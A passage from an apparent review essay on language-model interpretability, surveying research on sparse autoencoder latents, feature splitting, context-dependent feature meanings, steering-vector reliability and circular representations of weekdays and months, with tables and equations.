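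However, about 30 per cent of the latents in the dictionaries of 4,096 did not persist, and the share was higher at 32,768. Some latents go unmatched even when the dictionary size stays the same. When the researchers retrained the Gemini SAEs from a different random starting point, 87 per cent of latents had a match at size 4,096 but only 54.5 per cent at 32,768. Under the theory, the missing matches could be due to rare atoms that the SAEs have not yet recovered. In dictionaries of 16,384 or more, common latents were indeed much more likely to persist. But SAEs are also trained on more examples of common patterns, which could make the latents for those patterns more stable even if atoms do not exist.

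The matching threshold is also too loose to distinguish an atom from a combination of two atoms. A "blue square" latent made equally of *blue* and *square* has a cosine similarity of 0.707 to each, so it could count as a match for either. Comparing firing patterns is a better test, because a "blue square" latent does not fire on most blue things. When a match required a correlation of 0.7 between firing strengths, 59.7 per cent of Gemini latents and 66.4 per cent of Nemotron latents persisted at size 4,096.

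To test the second prediction, the researchers trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on five collections of text, including one with Wikipedia-based datasets and one without. Any two SAEs shared between 26 and 59 per cent of their directions. For comparison, they used principal component analysis, an older method that finds perpendicular directions along which the data vary most. Those directions overlapped by at most 15 per cent and usually by about 1 per cent.

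The SAEs' agreement is therefore not just a result of similar data. But principal components are an easy baseline to beat, because a small change in the data can rotate components of similar importance into one another. Eight of the ten pairs of collections also shared at least one dataset.

The third test used word prefixes, cities with their countries and continents, and biological species. For each category, the researchers chose the latent that best identified it in half of the data and tested that latent on the other half. On average, the two largest dictionaries did best at every level of all three hierarchies. The largest Gemini dictionary also had chains of latents running from broad to narrow, such as food, potatoes and hash browns.

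### Molecules and the return of the "a" latent

Splitting seems to conflict with these results, since it makes broad latents disappear. Peng and colleagues explain it by supposing that small dictionaries learn "molecules", directions that combine several atoms. In their example, a text about a cat activates the atoms *pet* and *cat*, while a text about a dog activates *pet* and *dog*. If every strength is 1 and the directions are perpendicular, the best dictionaries of each size are:

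| Latents | Directions | Latent for all pets? | Active per text | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 × *pet* + *cat* + *dog* | Yes | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | *pet* + *cat*, *pet* + *dog* | No | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | *pet*, *cat*, *dog* | Yes | 2 | 0 |

The general latent disappears in the second dictionary and returns in the third. But the second dictionary already has no error, so training an SAE would not favor the third unless the strengths varied. If *pet* has strength 1 and *cat* has strength 0.5, the *pet* + *cat* latent fits best by adding 0.75 of each, which leaves a squared error of 0.125. Separate latents avoid this error only if the SAE can use two at once.

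Something similar happened in the Gemini SAEs with words that start with "a". The table shows how often a latent fired on words with each two-letter prefix:

| Dictionary size | Latent | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | "a" | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | "a" | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 2,048 | "ab" | 0% | 87% | 0% | 0% |
| 131,072 | "a" | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |
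| 131,072 | "ab" | 0% | 75% | 0% | 0% |

In the middle dictionary, the "ab" latent's direction included some of the general "a" direction, as the theory predicts. However, the largest dictionary also had four times as many active latents as the other two. When the researchers gave the smaller dictionaries the same 128 active latents, the general "a" latent no longer disappeared. They conclude that splitting may come mainly from allowing too few active latents.

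This is further evidence that splitting comes from the method. It also weakens the most surprising prediction, that a lost parent would return as the dictionary grew, because much of the effect came from the number of active latents. No single setting improves everything. In Gemini, the smaller dictionaries with 128 active latents persisted less well, although this may be partly because some of the larger dictionaries they were compared with had only 64.

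Molecules could also explain some polysemantic latents. One latent in the Gemini dictionary of 4,096 latents responded to mathematical transforms and to a question about Autobots, the robots in the *Transformers* films. The researchers approximated its direction with 17 latents from the largest dictionary, including ones for the word "transform", the film franchise and electrical transformers.

The largest dictionary stands in for the atoms here, and there is no larger one to show whether its latents would break up too. Leask and colleagues got similarly sensible results in the opposite direction, by breaking up latents from a large dictionary into parts that resembled latents from a smaller one. So being able to rewrite one set of directions in terms of another does not show which set is more basic.

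Even on this theory, the Golden Gate Bridge latent is probably not an atom. Latents for other places in San Francisco, such as Alcatraz, were near it in Anthropic's dictionary. Peng and colleagues suggest that their directions are similar because they all contain an atom for the area, and that Anthropic's sparsity penalty was too high to separate that atom out.

### What a holist could accept

The postulate assumes much of what a holist would dispute. Like an SAE's decoder, it requires each part to add the same direction in every text, so any effect of *toy* on what *lion* contributes would need a separate atom. That atom would occur only when both *toy* and *lion* did, which violates the richness assumption in the first theorem and the separation assumption in the second. The third theorem allows a feature to depend on one parent, but not on two. The uniqueness results therefore do not cover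 the kind of interaction that holists consider typical of meaning.

The first theorem does not apply to ordinary hierarchies either. Richness requires *labrador* to occur in some texts without *dog*, so a model with such a hierarchy cannot be rich. The theory's proof that its atoms are unique therefore does not cover the hierarchies in the third test.

Even if the postulate were true, it would not establish semantic atomism, since a stable feature could get its meaning from its relations to other features. Peng and colleagues compare stable features to concepts that nearly all languages have words for, such as "river" and "knee". The fact that so many languages share these concepts is evidence that some concepts are especially useful, which both holists and atomists can accept.

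A latent with a stable direction can still fire on different inputs in different SAEs. Nelson and colleagues prove that, for some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct the activations equally well while making different latents fire. In their tests on Pythia-160M, two TopK SAEs had similar dictionaries, but only about 40 per cent of the latents that fired in either SAE fired in both.

A latent can also respond to different things in different kinds of text. Dorrell describes an SAE latent in GPT-2 Small that responded to islands and beaches in ordinary web text but to nested indentation in computer code, although its direction was the same in both cases.

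Embedding models are also a favourable place to look for atoms, because their designers train them to place texts with similar meanings close together. The tests covered embeddings of whole texts, not the activations passed between a language model's layers, so they could not show whether a feature has the same effect wherever it occurs. Peng and colleagues suggest testing their predictions on the residual stream next.

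## How context changes what a feature responds to and what it does

Researchers can vary the context to test whether a feature keeps its trigger, direction and effect. They can change the sentence around a word, the conversation before a question, or the prompt to which they add a direction. Something changes in nearly all of these experiments, but it is harder to tell whether the feature has changed or its label was wrong from the start.

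### Words with several senses

The word "space" can mean the region beyond the atmosphere or a gap between two things. If latents have fixed triggers, the two senses should activate different latents, and two uses of one sense should activate the same latent. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* with 1,112 pairs of sentences. Each pair shares a word, used in the same sense in half of the pairs and in different senses in the other half. For example, a sentence about the space between someone's teeth is paired with one about astronauts walking in outer space for different senses, and with one about an open space in a jungle for the same sense.

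The researchers ran the sentences through GPT-2 Small and identified the latent that fired most strongly on the shared word. In the context of astronauts, this latent made words such as "flight" and "gravity" more likely. In the context of teeth, it made "Layout", "occupied" and "vacated" more likely, although "shuttle" was also among its top seven words.

Accuracy rose with dictionary size and levelled off at about 49,000 latents, or 64 times the length of an activation. ReLU SAEs did better than JumpReLU SAEs, which did better than TopK SAEs, even though the two newer types were designed to improve the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity. Different senses were more likely to have different top latents from about the sixth of the model's 12 layers onwards. They were also more likely to do so in SAEs trained on the output of attention than in those trained on the MLP or the residual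 stream. This fits attention's role of bringing in context, but an SAE whose latents fired at random would score best on this measure. On the combined score, which also requires matching senses to share a latent, attention did worse than the other two.

These results support the earlier point that fixed latents can handle words whose meanings vary, as token-in-context latents do. But the test measures whether one word's senses activate different latents, which is easier than showing that each latent has one sense. Its errors are also ambiguous, because if both senses of "space" share a top latent, that latent may represent the word itself while other latents distinguish the senses more weakly. Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that the strongest latent may be unrelated to the word's meaning, and suggest comparing all the active latents instead.

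One could also check whether the latent for the "gap" sense fires on "gap" and "clearing" in sentences that do not contain "space". If it does, the label describes a meaning and not just the word "space" in certain contexts. The case for context-dependent meaning would be stronger if a single latent fired on both senses of "space", no other latent distinguished them, and removing it affected different predictions for each sense.

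### Labels that hold for one body of text

Researchers found a related problem before they applied SAEs to language models. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran about 625,000 sentences from four collections through BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. They then examined the ten sentences in each collection that most activated a given neuron in the last layer. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the question-and-answer site Quora were questions about the meanings of songs. Those from a set of Wikipedia passages described events on particular dates, and those from novels described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

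The neurons examined had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. Two annotators both saw a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets of top sentences for neurons and 82 per cent of those for random directions, compared with 14 per cent of randomly chosen sets. A convincing pattern in the top examples is therefore poor evidence that a direction is a feature.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to how sentences are arranged in BERT's activation space. Each collection of sentences occupies its own region, and sentences close together tend to be similar. The sentences furthest along almost any direction within a collection will therefore often have something in common, but what they share will differ between collections.

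Some directions were consistently related to words. The researchers sorted each collection's sentences into five groups by how strongly they activated a neuron, then checked whether a word became steadily more or less frequent from one group to the next. This happened for 23 to 30 per cent of neuron-word pairs within a single collection, compared with the 1.7 per cent expected by chance. Only 1.6 per cent of pairs showed the same trend in all four collections, though this is still far more than expected by chance.

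Like neurons and random directions, an SAE latent can lack a single meaning, which is more surprising because SAEs are meant to find better directions. Dorrell's latent, for example, responds to islands in web text and indentation in code. That dictionary may have been too small, or trained on too little code, to learn two latents.

To test this explanation, researchers could label latents using one collection of texts, check the labels on other collections at every activation strength, and then retrain the SAE with more latents and a more even mix of texts. If separate latents for islands and indentation appeared, the first dictionary might have combined two features in one latent. Larger dictionaries can also split a single feature, so researchers would need to check that the new latents affected the model's predictions differently. If the latent never split and had the same effect on the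 model's predictions in both kinds of text, it might represent one property that English has no word for.

### When a prompt rearranges familiar words

A prompt can also change how the activations for different words relate to one another. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed unrelated words such as "apple", "bird", "sand" and "math" at random on a grid. They moved at random between neighbouring squares and listed the words they landed on. They gave Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, only this list and had it predict the next word.

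The researchers averaged each word's activations over the most recent 50 tokens and plotted the averages along the two directions in which they varied most. With enough context, the words formed a grid like the hidden one. In another version, the researchers arranged words in a ring, with "apple" and "orange" on opposite sides. The two words were still fairly close together at layer 6 but almost opposite each other at layer 26.

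To measure the change, Park and colleagues used the Dirichlet energy, which is low when neighbouring words have similar activations:

$$E = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\|h_i - h_j\|^2$$

Here $h_i$ is the average activation for word $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The energy reached its minimum shortly before the model became much better at predicting valid next words. Copying neighbours that had already appeared in the list could not explain how accuracy rose.

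Park and colleagues connect their results to conceptual role semantics, the theory that a concept's meaning comes from its role in thought and inference. The grid gives "apple" a new role, and the word's activation changes to match. But this change is a problem for a fixed dictionary only if it cannot be described as adding or removing fixed directions.

An experiment with the days of the week suggests that a language model can sometimes keep the usual relations between words while adding new ones from context. Models normally arrange the days in a circle, and Park and colleagues used a prompt that linked them in a different order. The usual circle remained in the two directions of greatest variation, while a ring in the new order appeared in the third and fourth. With enough context, the model still followed the new order in its predictions. The old relations between "apple" and "orange"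 may likewise have survived in directions that the plots left out.

A more direct test would replace only the word "apple" with "piano" throughout a list. If the grid moved both words' activations by about the same amount in the same direction, the network would be adding a direction for that position in the grid, whatever word was there, and a dictionary could include a latent for it. If the change depended heavily on the word, a short list of fixed directions would not be enough. The SAE's training data should include such lists, because otherwise the SAE might fail simply because it was never trained on one.

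It is also unclear how fully the model adopts the new arrangement. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) reproduced the effect but found that models often could not flexibly use what they had learned. The representation of "apple" may move relative to those of the other words without much change in how the model uses it.

### A factuality direction during a conversation

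Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested whether a direction for factuality stays reliable as a conversation develops. They gave Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, followed by either "Yes" or "No". They used the activations on the answers to fit a direction that separated factual answers from non-factual ones.

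The researchers then told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it some deliberately false answers. On new questions, false answers scored higher than true ones along the factuality direction. A direction for ethics also reversed. The obvious explanation is that the directions represented which answer was expected of the model, so they fitted a new factuality direction on questions from both ordinary and opposite-day prompts, to separate true answers from false ones in either case.

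The new direction still failed in longer conversations. One was a published exchange about whether the model was conscious, and the other was a role play in which the model described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. General facts stayed on the correct side of the direction. Questions related to the conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?", reversed. (The researchers counted "No" as the factual answer.) The accuracy of the model's own answers also fell:

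| Questions about | No conversation | After consciousness conversation | After chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | 0% |

The reversal occurred both when the researchers replayed existing scripts and when Gemma wrote its own replies. In a script where two models argued about whether they were conscious, the scores shifted back and forth as the speaker changed. Science fiction stories on similar themes had much less effect. The reversal was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, and the 4-billion-parameter version showed little change.

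Despite the paper's title, the direction stayed fixed, because the researchers used the same one throughout each conversation. The answers that scored highly on it changed, so the result mainly concerns the trigger. The old direction still worked for general facts, which it should not have done if the network had simply moved factuality to a different direction. Lampinen and colleagues think the model may be playing a role. In that case, the direction might represent something like "true according to the current character". Its trigger could then be the same throughout, and "factual" would be the wrong label for it.

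Researchers could test for a stable factuality feature by fitting a direction to both general and conversation-related questions, taken from many points in many conversations, and then trying it on new conversations. If the direction still separated truth from falsehood, the network would have such a feature, and the original fit would have missed it. If only a direction for the character's opinions carried over, the label would need correcting. If neither carried over, the case for context-dependent features would be much stronger.

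Lampinen and colleagues also see their results as a challenge to SAEs, since researchers usually interpret a latent as having one meaning throughout a text. But they did not test any SAE latents. Repeating the experiment with an SAE would show whether individual latents reverse or whether other latents, perhaps for role play, become active and account for the difference.

### Correct answers and likely answers

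An experiment on directions for "correctness" shows how relabeling a direction can remove an apparent dependence on context. Models usually assign correct answers a higher likelihood than wrong ones, so a direction that separates the two could represent either correctness or likelihood. In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguished between these possibilities in four Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 models. They define an answer's likelihood as the total probability of all the texts a model could produce to give that answer.

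They trained some probes on pairs in which the model preferred the correct answer and others on pairs in which it preferred the wrong one, always labelling the correct answer positive. On the same test questions, the first group did better than a baseline that chose answers by their average log-probability, and the second did worse. The team also trained probes only on pairs of wrong answers, with the more likely one labelled positive. These probes still tended to pick correct answers in the test and beat the baseline on two of the datasets.

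The same ambiguity affected steering. In Gemma 3 4B, the researchers built a vector from the difference between correct and wrong answers and added it to the model's activations. This pushed the model towards whichever answer it already preferred, correct or wrong.

Suppose a model gives a wrong answer a probability of 60 per cent and the correct one 30 per cent, a ratio of 2 to 1. A vector that multiplies the ratio by 1.6 in favour of the likelier answer raises it to 3.2 to 1. On another question where the probabilities were reversed, the vector would favour the correct answer by the same factor. Its effects on the two questions are opposite if it is labelled "correctness", but the same if it is labelled "strengthen the model's preference".

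This might also explain part of what happened in the chakras conversation, where the model's own answers changed along with the scores. Lampinen and colleagues used opposite day to try to separate truth from behaviour, but with only one kind of prompt. They could apply Yu and colleagues' method by looking for questions where the model's preferred answer differs from what its character would believe.

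### Steering that works on some prompts and backfires on others

Earlier work on steering had already found large differences between prompts. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) used 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions about behaviours such as sycophancy. For each behaviour, they averaged the differences between activations on answers that showed it and answers that did not, which gave them a steering vector. They added different multiples of this vector to the activations of Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B and measured

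$$m = \text{logit}(y_+) - \text{logit}(y_-)$$

where the logits are the model's scores for the answer that shows the behaviour and the one that does not. If the vector works, $m$ should rise as the multiple increases. In several datasets, it fell for almost half of the questions. Some of the variation depended on whether the desired answer was labelled A or B, or was "Yes" or "No", although the researchers had balanced these in the data they used to build the vectors.

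Tan and colleagues point out that any smooth function looks linear over a small enough range, so a vector's success on similar prompts is weak evidence that it works everywhere. When they added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, the vectors that had worked well before generally still did, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. However, some vectors carried over badly.

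Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that steering Llama 2 7B moved about a third of all answers the wrong way, with the share ranging from 3 to 50 per cent across 36 datasets. They also built vectors for the same behaviour using seven prompt formats. The cosine similarities between these vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, yet the vectors worked about equally well on average, so no single direction could be called *the* direction for the behaviour.

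Steering was more reliable when the activation differences for individual questions pointed in similar directions. Braun and colleagues conclude that steering is unreliable when no coherent direction represents the behaviour. In a longer account of this work, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) argues that adding one vector is often too simple to match how a model represents a behaviour.

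The scattered differences have two possible explanations. A behaviour such as "willing to accept correction" may involve several features, each with a fixed direction and effect, so an average of them will suit some questions better than others. Or the model may represent the behaviour with one feature whose direction depends on the context.

Newer steering methods could help distinguish these explanations because they adapt to each input. *IDEEA* (2026) keeps several directions for the same concept and picks one based on the current activation, while *Where to Steer* (2026) picks the layer. The original label probably covered several stable features if a few directions were enough and each suited a set of prompts that people could describe. This would be less plausible if every new kind of prompt required another direction.

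These experiments use averages over many questions, so they do not directly test the effects of SAE latents. Researchers could repeat them with latents whose triggers they had checked in many kinds of text, and should keep the added strengths within the natural range. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) used vectors much larger than the models' natural changes. In a Llama model, the vector for the intended task had an effect of 0.82, while four comparison vectors of the same length had effects between −0.32 and 0.09. In a Qwen model, the intended vector had an effect of 0.54, but three comparison vectors had larger effects, between 0.61 and 0.67. The effect in Qwen is therefore weak evidence about what the intended vector represents.

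### Why a fixed meaning can have opposite effects

Even a feature with a completely stable meaning can change a model's answers in opposite ways. In an invented example, let $a$ be the strength of a feature for "the review is negative". Let $b$ be 1 if the question is "Did the critic dislike the film?" and 0 if it is "Did the critic like the film?" A later layer could compute the score for "Yes" as

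$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b)$$

| Question | Score for "Yes" when $a = 0$ | Score for "Yes" when $a = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Did the critic dislike the film? | 0 | 1 |
| Did the critic like the film? | 0 | −1 |

Adding the feature raises the score for one question and lowers it for the other, although the feature means "negative review" both times. A feature can therefore have opposite effects without changing its meaning, but "makes the model say yes" would be a bad label for this one because its effect depends on the question.

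Lampinen and colleagues found a reversal of this kind. They fitted a direction to Gemma's activations just before it answered. Adding this direction normally made the model more likely to answer "Yes" to questions about chakras, but after the long conversation about chakras, it made "No" more likely. The effect did not reverse for the consciousness questions, so finding that the direction worked in one long conversation did not guarantee that it would work in another.

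To explain the reversal, researchers would have to examine the layers between the point where they add the direction and the model's answer. If the direction first changed the same later features in both contexts, and only the final step from those features to the answer differed, its immediate effect would be stable. If it changed different features from the start, the label would be inaccurate for its effects inside the model as well as its effects on the answers.

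### Neurons that may represent relations

Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, suggests that some polysemantic neurons compute a relation between the things they respond to, rather than merely storing unrelated features. A neuron that responds to "late" and "party" might represent "fashionable", while one that responds to "late" and "meeting" might represent "problematic". An SAE that separated the words in each pair would then lose the relation the neuron computes.

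Claflin trained an SAE with 50,000 latents on OpenLLaMA 3B, together with a second component that uses the latents' firing strengths to predict what the SAE's reconstruction misses. One part of this component is linear. The other part multiplies the firing strengths of pairs of latents:

$$\sum_{i<j} (v_i \odot v_j)\, f_i f_j$$

Here $v_i$ is a list of numbers learned for latent $i$, and $\odot$ multiplies two such lists entry by entry. If either latent is inactive, the pair contributes nothing. The combined system had 41 per cent less reconstruction error than an ordinary SAE.

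However, most of the improvement does not require relations. The linear part adds a fixed vector for each latent in proportion to how strongly it fires, as an SAE's decoder already does. Claflin also measured how much the reconstructions distorted the model's predictions. The linear part alone reduced this distortion by 50.9 per cent, and the multiplying part alone by 8.6 per cent. Together they reduced it by 51.9 per cent, only one percentage point more than the linear part alone.

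Claflin then looked for a relation between formality and emotion, using texts that were formal or informal and emotional or neutral. From 7,500 "integration features" extracted from the multiplying part, he chose the one whose activity varied most across the four kinds of text. Changing its strength affected the scores of formal and emotional words in a way that the separate effects of formality and emotion could not explain (p = 0.027). This is modest evidence from one feature in one small model. Claflin could not say what such features meant, since the texts that activated them most had little in common beyond words like "that" and closing brackets.

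The proposal also fits some neurons better than others. Bricken and colleagues described a neuron that activates on both academic citations and Korean text, and it is hard to think of a useful relation between the two.

The "late" and "party" case would be easy to test with sentences about lateness, parties, both and neither. If the neuron merely stores two features, then after subtracting the "neither" input from the others, its input for "both" should be roughly the sum of its inputs for each alone. A larger or smaller input would suggest that an earlier layer had already combined the features. Researchers should measure the input before the neuron's ReLU or similar step, because that step can itself create an interaction, as it did in the earlier example of a latent for "the" in mathematical text.

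If the network did represent "fashionably late" as something more than lateness plus a party, a dictionary could still give it a latent with a fixed direction. It could do this for a few such relations, but 1,000 features form 499,500 pairs. Whether a dictionary could cover them all this way depends on how many pairs have a relation of their own, which Claflin's experiments did not measure.

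## Concepts represented by groups of directions

A network can represent relations between concepts without giving each relation its own direction, by storing the concepts as points in a shared structure. In the best-studied example, found in several language models, the activations for the days of the week lie roughly on a circle, in calendar order.

### Tuesday as a place on a circle

Suppose the circle has a radius of 1 and Monday is at angle zero. Each day is then 360/7, or about 51.4, degrees further round than the last:

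| Day | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tuesday | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 0.62 | −0.78 |

Neither coordinate means anything by itself. Tuesday has the same first coordinate as Sunday, and rotating the whole circle would change the coordinates but not the distances between days. If every day moved forward one place, the point (0.62, 0.78) would stand for Monday. It stands for Tuesday only because it comes one step after Monday and one step before Wednesday. The arrangement could also simplify calculation, since a network could add two days to any day by rotating its point by 103 degrees.

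An atomist can reply that an SAE could describe this circle with seven ordinary latents. For example, a latent with encoder weights (0.62, 0.78) and a bias of −0.7 would fire only on Tuesday, whose dot product with the weights is 1. The dot product is 0.62 for Monday and Wednesday and lower for the other days, so the bias keeps the latent off. The label "Tuesday" would be accurate, but it would leave out the order of the days. How much that matters depends on whether the network uses the order.

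### How Engels and colleagues found the circles

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, define what separates a multi-dimensional feature from a collection of simpler ones. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its axes splits it into two parts, $a$ and $b$, that meet either of these conditions:

- The parts are independent, so $p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b)$. Latitude and longitude might be an example.
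- The feature is a mixture of cases that never overlap, and in one of them $b$ is always zero. Breeds of dog would be an example if each had its own direction.

A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift can split it into independent parts or into a mixture. A full circle is irreducible. If its first coordinate is −0.22, the second can only be 0.97 or −0.97, so the two are not independent, and rotating the axes does not make them so. The circle is not a mixture either, because a straight line meets it in at most two points. Seven isolated points, one for each day of the week, do not meet the strict definition, because a line through Monday and Tuesday contains two-sevenths of them. In practice, the researchers measure how reducible a feature is by how much one part reveals about the other and how many points lie close to a single line.

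To find such features, they grouped SAE latents with similar decoder directions, reconstructed activations from one group at a time, and looked for structure in the results. In GPT-2 Small, they found circles for days of the week, months and the years of the twentieth century. The groups containing these circles ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 for irreducibility. Mistral 7B, a larger model, also had circles for days and months.

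The team then tested whether models used the circles to complete sentences such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B completed 31 of 49 such sentences correctly, and 125 of 144 about months. The researchers moved the activation for the starting day to another day's place on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with an average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as effectively as replacing the whole activation. When they tried points inside and outside the circle, each point's angle largely determined which day Mistral used.

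They also repeated the test with the plane identified by the SAE latents. At layer 8, the new answer outscored the old one by 2.0 on average, compared with 2.6 for a circle fitted directly to the activations. When the researchers used the same two circles at layer 6, the SAE circle still worked, with a margin of 2.3, but the fitted circle had almost no effect. A group of latents can therefore locate a structure that no single latent's label describes.

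### Whether the model calculates by moving round the circle

The test shows that the circle carries information the model needs, but the model may not calculate by rotating it. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B uses ordinary addition. To find the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the activation from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Copying in the other direction produced the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60 per cent of cases, and never produced a month.

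The model combined the two numbers at layer 18, but the answer's place on the month circle only became detectable at layers 22 to 25. The circles used in the addition represent numbers and have periods such as 2, 5 and 10. The model uses them for months, weekdays, hours and plain sums. The role of "August" in the calculation therefore depends on its link to the number 8 as well as on its place among the months.

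It is also unclear whether positions between the days on the circle mean anything. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday, as if the circle represented continuous time. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) reproduced this shift in Llama 3.1 8B, but the shift was at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "notably dusty" caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large move in a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours.

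In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), steering round the circle of weekdays changed the model's predictions smoothly. Gupta and colleagues found that this happened only when they steered close to the output. When they steered at layer 2, the predictions changed little near each day and rapidly between days. They conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle. This fits the atomist's seven latents better than a continuous ring would. But weekdays are already discrete, and the researchers leave continuous concepts such as colour for later work.

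To test the effect of context, they took passages of web text that ended in a weekday and swapped in each of the other six days. Changing the passage shifted the activations for all seven days together and largely preserved their arrangement. Subtracting this shared shift reduced the scatter of each day's activations from 0.65 to 0.23 of the circle's radius. A day's position relative to the other days is thus more stable than its absolute position. A holist could cite this as support, but the same result would occur if the network added a direction for the context to a fixed direction for each day.

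### How SAEs divide up a curve

Curves are a natural way to store quantities. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), a study of how a language model counts to break lines of text, points out that a separate perpendicular direction for every number would waste space, while a single direction would not be expressive enough. Researchers call such curves and their higher-dimensional equivalents manifolds.

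*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways an SAE could describe a concept manifold. In capture, the same few latents fire everywhere on the manifold, at strengths that vary with position. In shattering, each latent fires on its own stretch of the manifold. In dilution, many latents with overlapping stretches fire together.

The sparsity penalty discourages capture for the same reason it favours a "blue square" latent. Three latents pointing 120 degrees apart can reconstruct every point on a circle, but adding a fourth midway between two of them would halve the penalty for points in its direction. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili, 2026) proves that extra latents can lower the L1 loss in this way even when the existing ones already reconstruct a feature exactly. Feature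 splitting can therefore occur even if the network has no smaller features to find, because each latent has only one direction.

Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on Llama 3.1 8B and counted how many latents each needed to reconstruct known manifolds, including those for days, colours and temperatures. The number of latents was well above the number of dimensions in the manifolds, which indicates dilution. For the manifold of calendar years, most SAEs had some latents that fired on years with the same last digit and others that carried information about the decade.

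The paper concludes that only the whole group of latents carries geometric meaning. That is true of the geometry, but the labels "ends in 7" and "1980s" each make sense alone and together pick out 1987, as the decompositional view would predict. The labels don't capture which years are close together, since 1989 and 1990 are adjacent but share neither a last digit nor a decade.

To find out which latents belong together, Bhalla and colleagues borrowed the Ising model from physics. It gives each pattern $s$ of active and inactive latents a probability $p(s)$, where

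$$\log p(s) = c + \sum_i h_i s_i + \sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\,s_i s_j$$

Here $c$ is a constant, $s_i$ is 1 if latent $i$ fires and −1 if it does not, and $h_i$ accounts for how often it fires overall. The coupling $J_{ij}$ is positive if two latents tend to fire together and negative if they tend not to, after allowing for the other latents. Latents that cover different parts of the same circle tend not to fire together, so a strong coupling of either sign suggests a shared structure. In a test on nine latents for colours, days and temperatures, these couplings clearly separated the three families, while the similarity between decoder directions, which Engels and colleagues had used, did not.

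### Dictionaries built from blocks

Instead of reassembling a manifold afterwards, researchers can let each dictionary entry cover several directions. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, call their version a block-sparse featurizer. It reconstructs an activation as

$$\hat{x} = \sum_{g \in S} z_g D_g$$

where $D_g$ contains the directions of block $g$, and $z_g$ is a short list of coordinates within that block. In two of their three variants, $S$ contains the $k$ blocks whose coordinate lists have the greatest length. The length measures how strongly a concept is present, and the coordinates give its position in the structure. A single weekday block could be active on every day, with coordinates of (0.62, 0.78) for Tuesday. The method limits how many blocks are active but not how many directions each active block uses.

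Fel and colleagues tested this on artificial data that combined straight lines with circles, spheres and other shapes. Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, ran a similar test with 128 features, half of them curved. Both teams measured how much of each feature's variance its best-matching latent or block could reconstruct:

| Method | Fel and colleagues | Jerpelea and Ananthram |
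|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE | about 0.53 | 0.36 |
| SAE with latents grouped after training | – | up to 0.65 |
| Blocks | 0.93 to 0.97 | 0.77 |

These tests show that blocks can recover manifolds from data that contain them. To compare methods on a real network, where the right answer is unknown, Fel and colleagues measured how many bits it takes to describe an activation to a given accuracy. Identifying which parts are active takes fewer bits with blocks. In a hypothetical case, identifying 10 active blocks out of 1,000 takes about 78 bits, while identifying 30 active latents out of 3,000 takes about 239. On DINOv3, an image model from Meta, blocks of two to four directions gave the shortest total description, which also includes the coordinates and the remaining error.

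InceptionV1, an older image model, has a well-known group of neurons that each respond to curves at certain orientations. SAE latents divide the orientations more finely, whereas a single block covered all of them. As the researchers rotated a curve through 360 degrees, 59 per cent of the variance in the block's output followed a pattern that repeated once per turn. Patterns that repeated two and three times per turn accounted for another 18 and 12 per cent.

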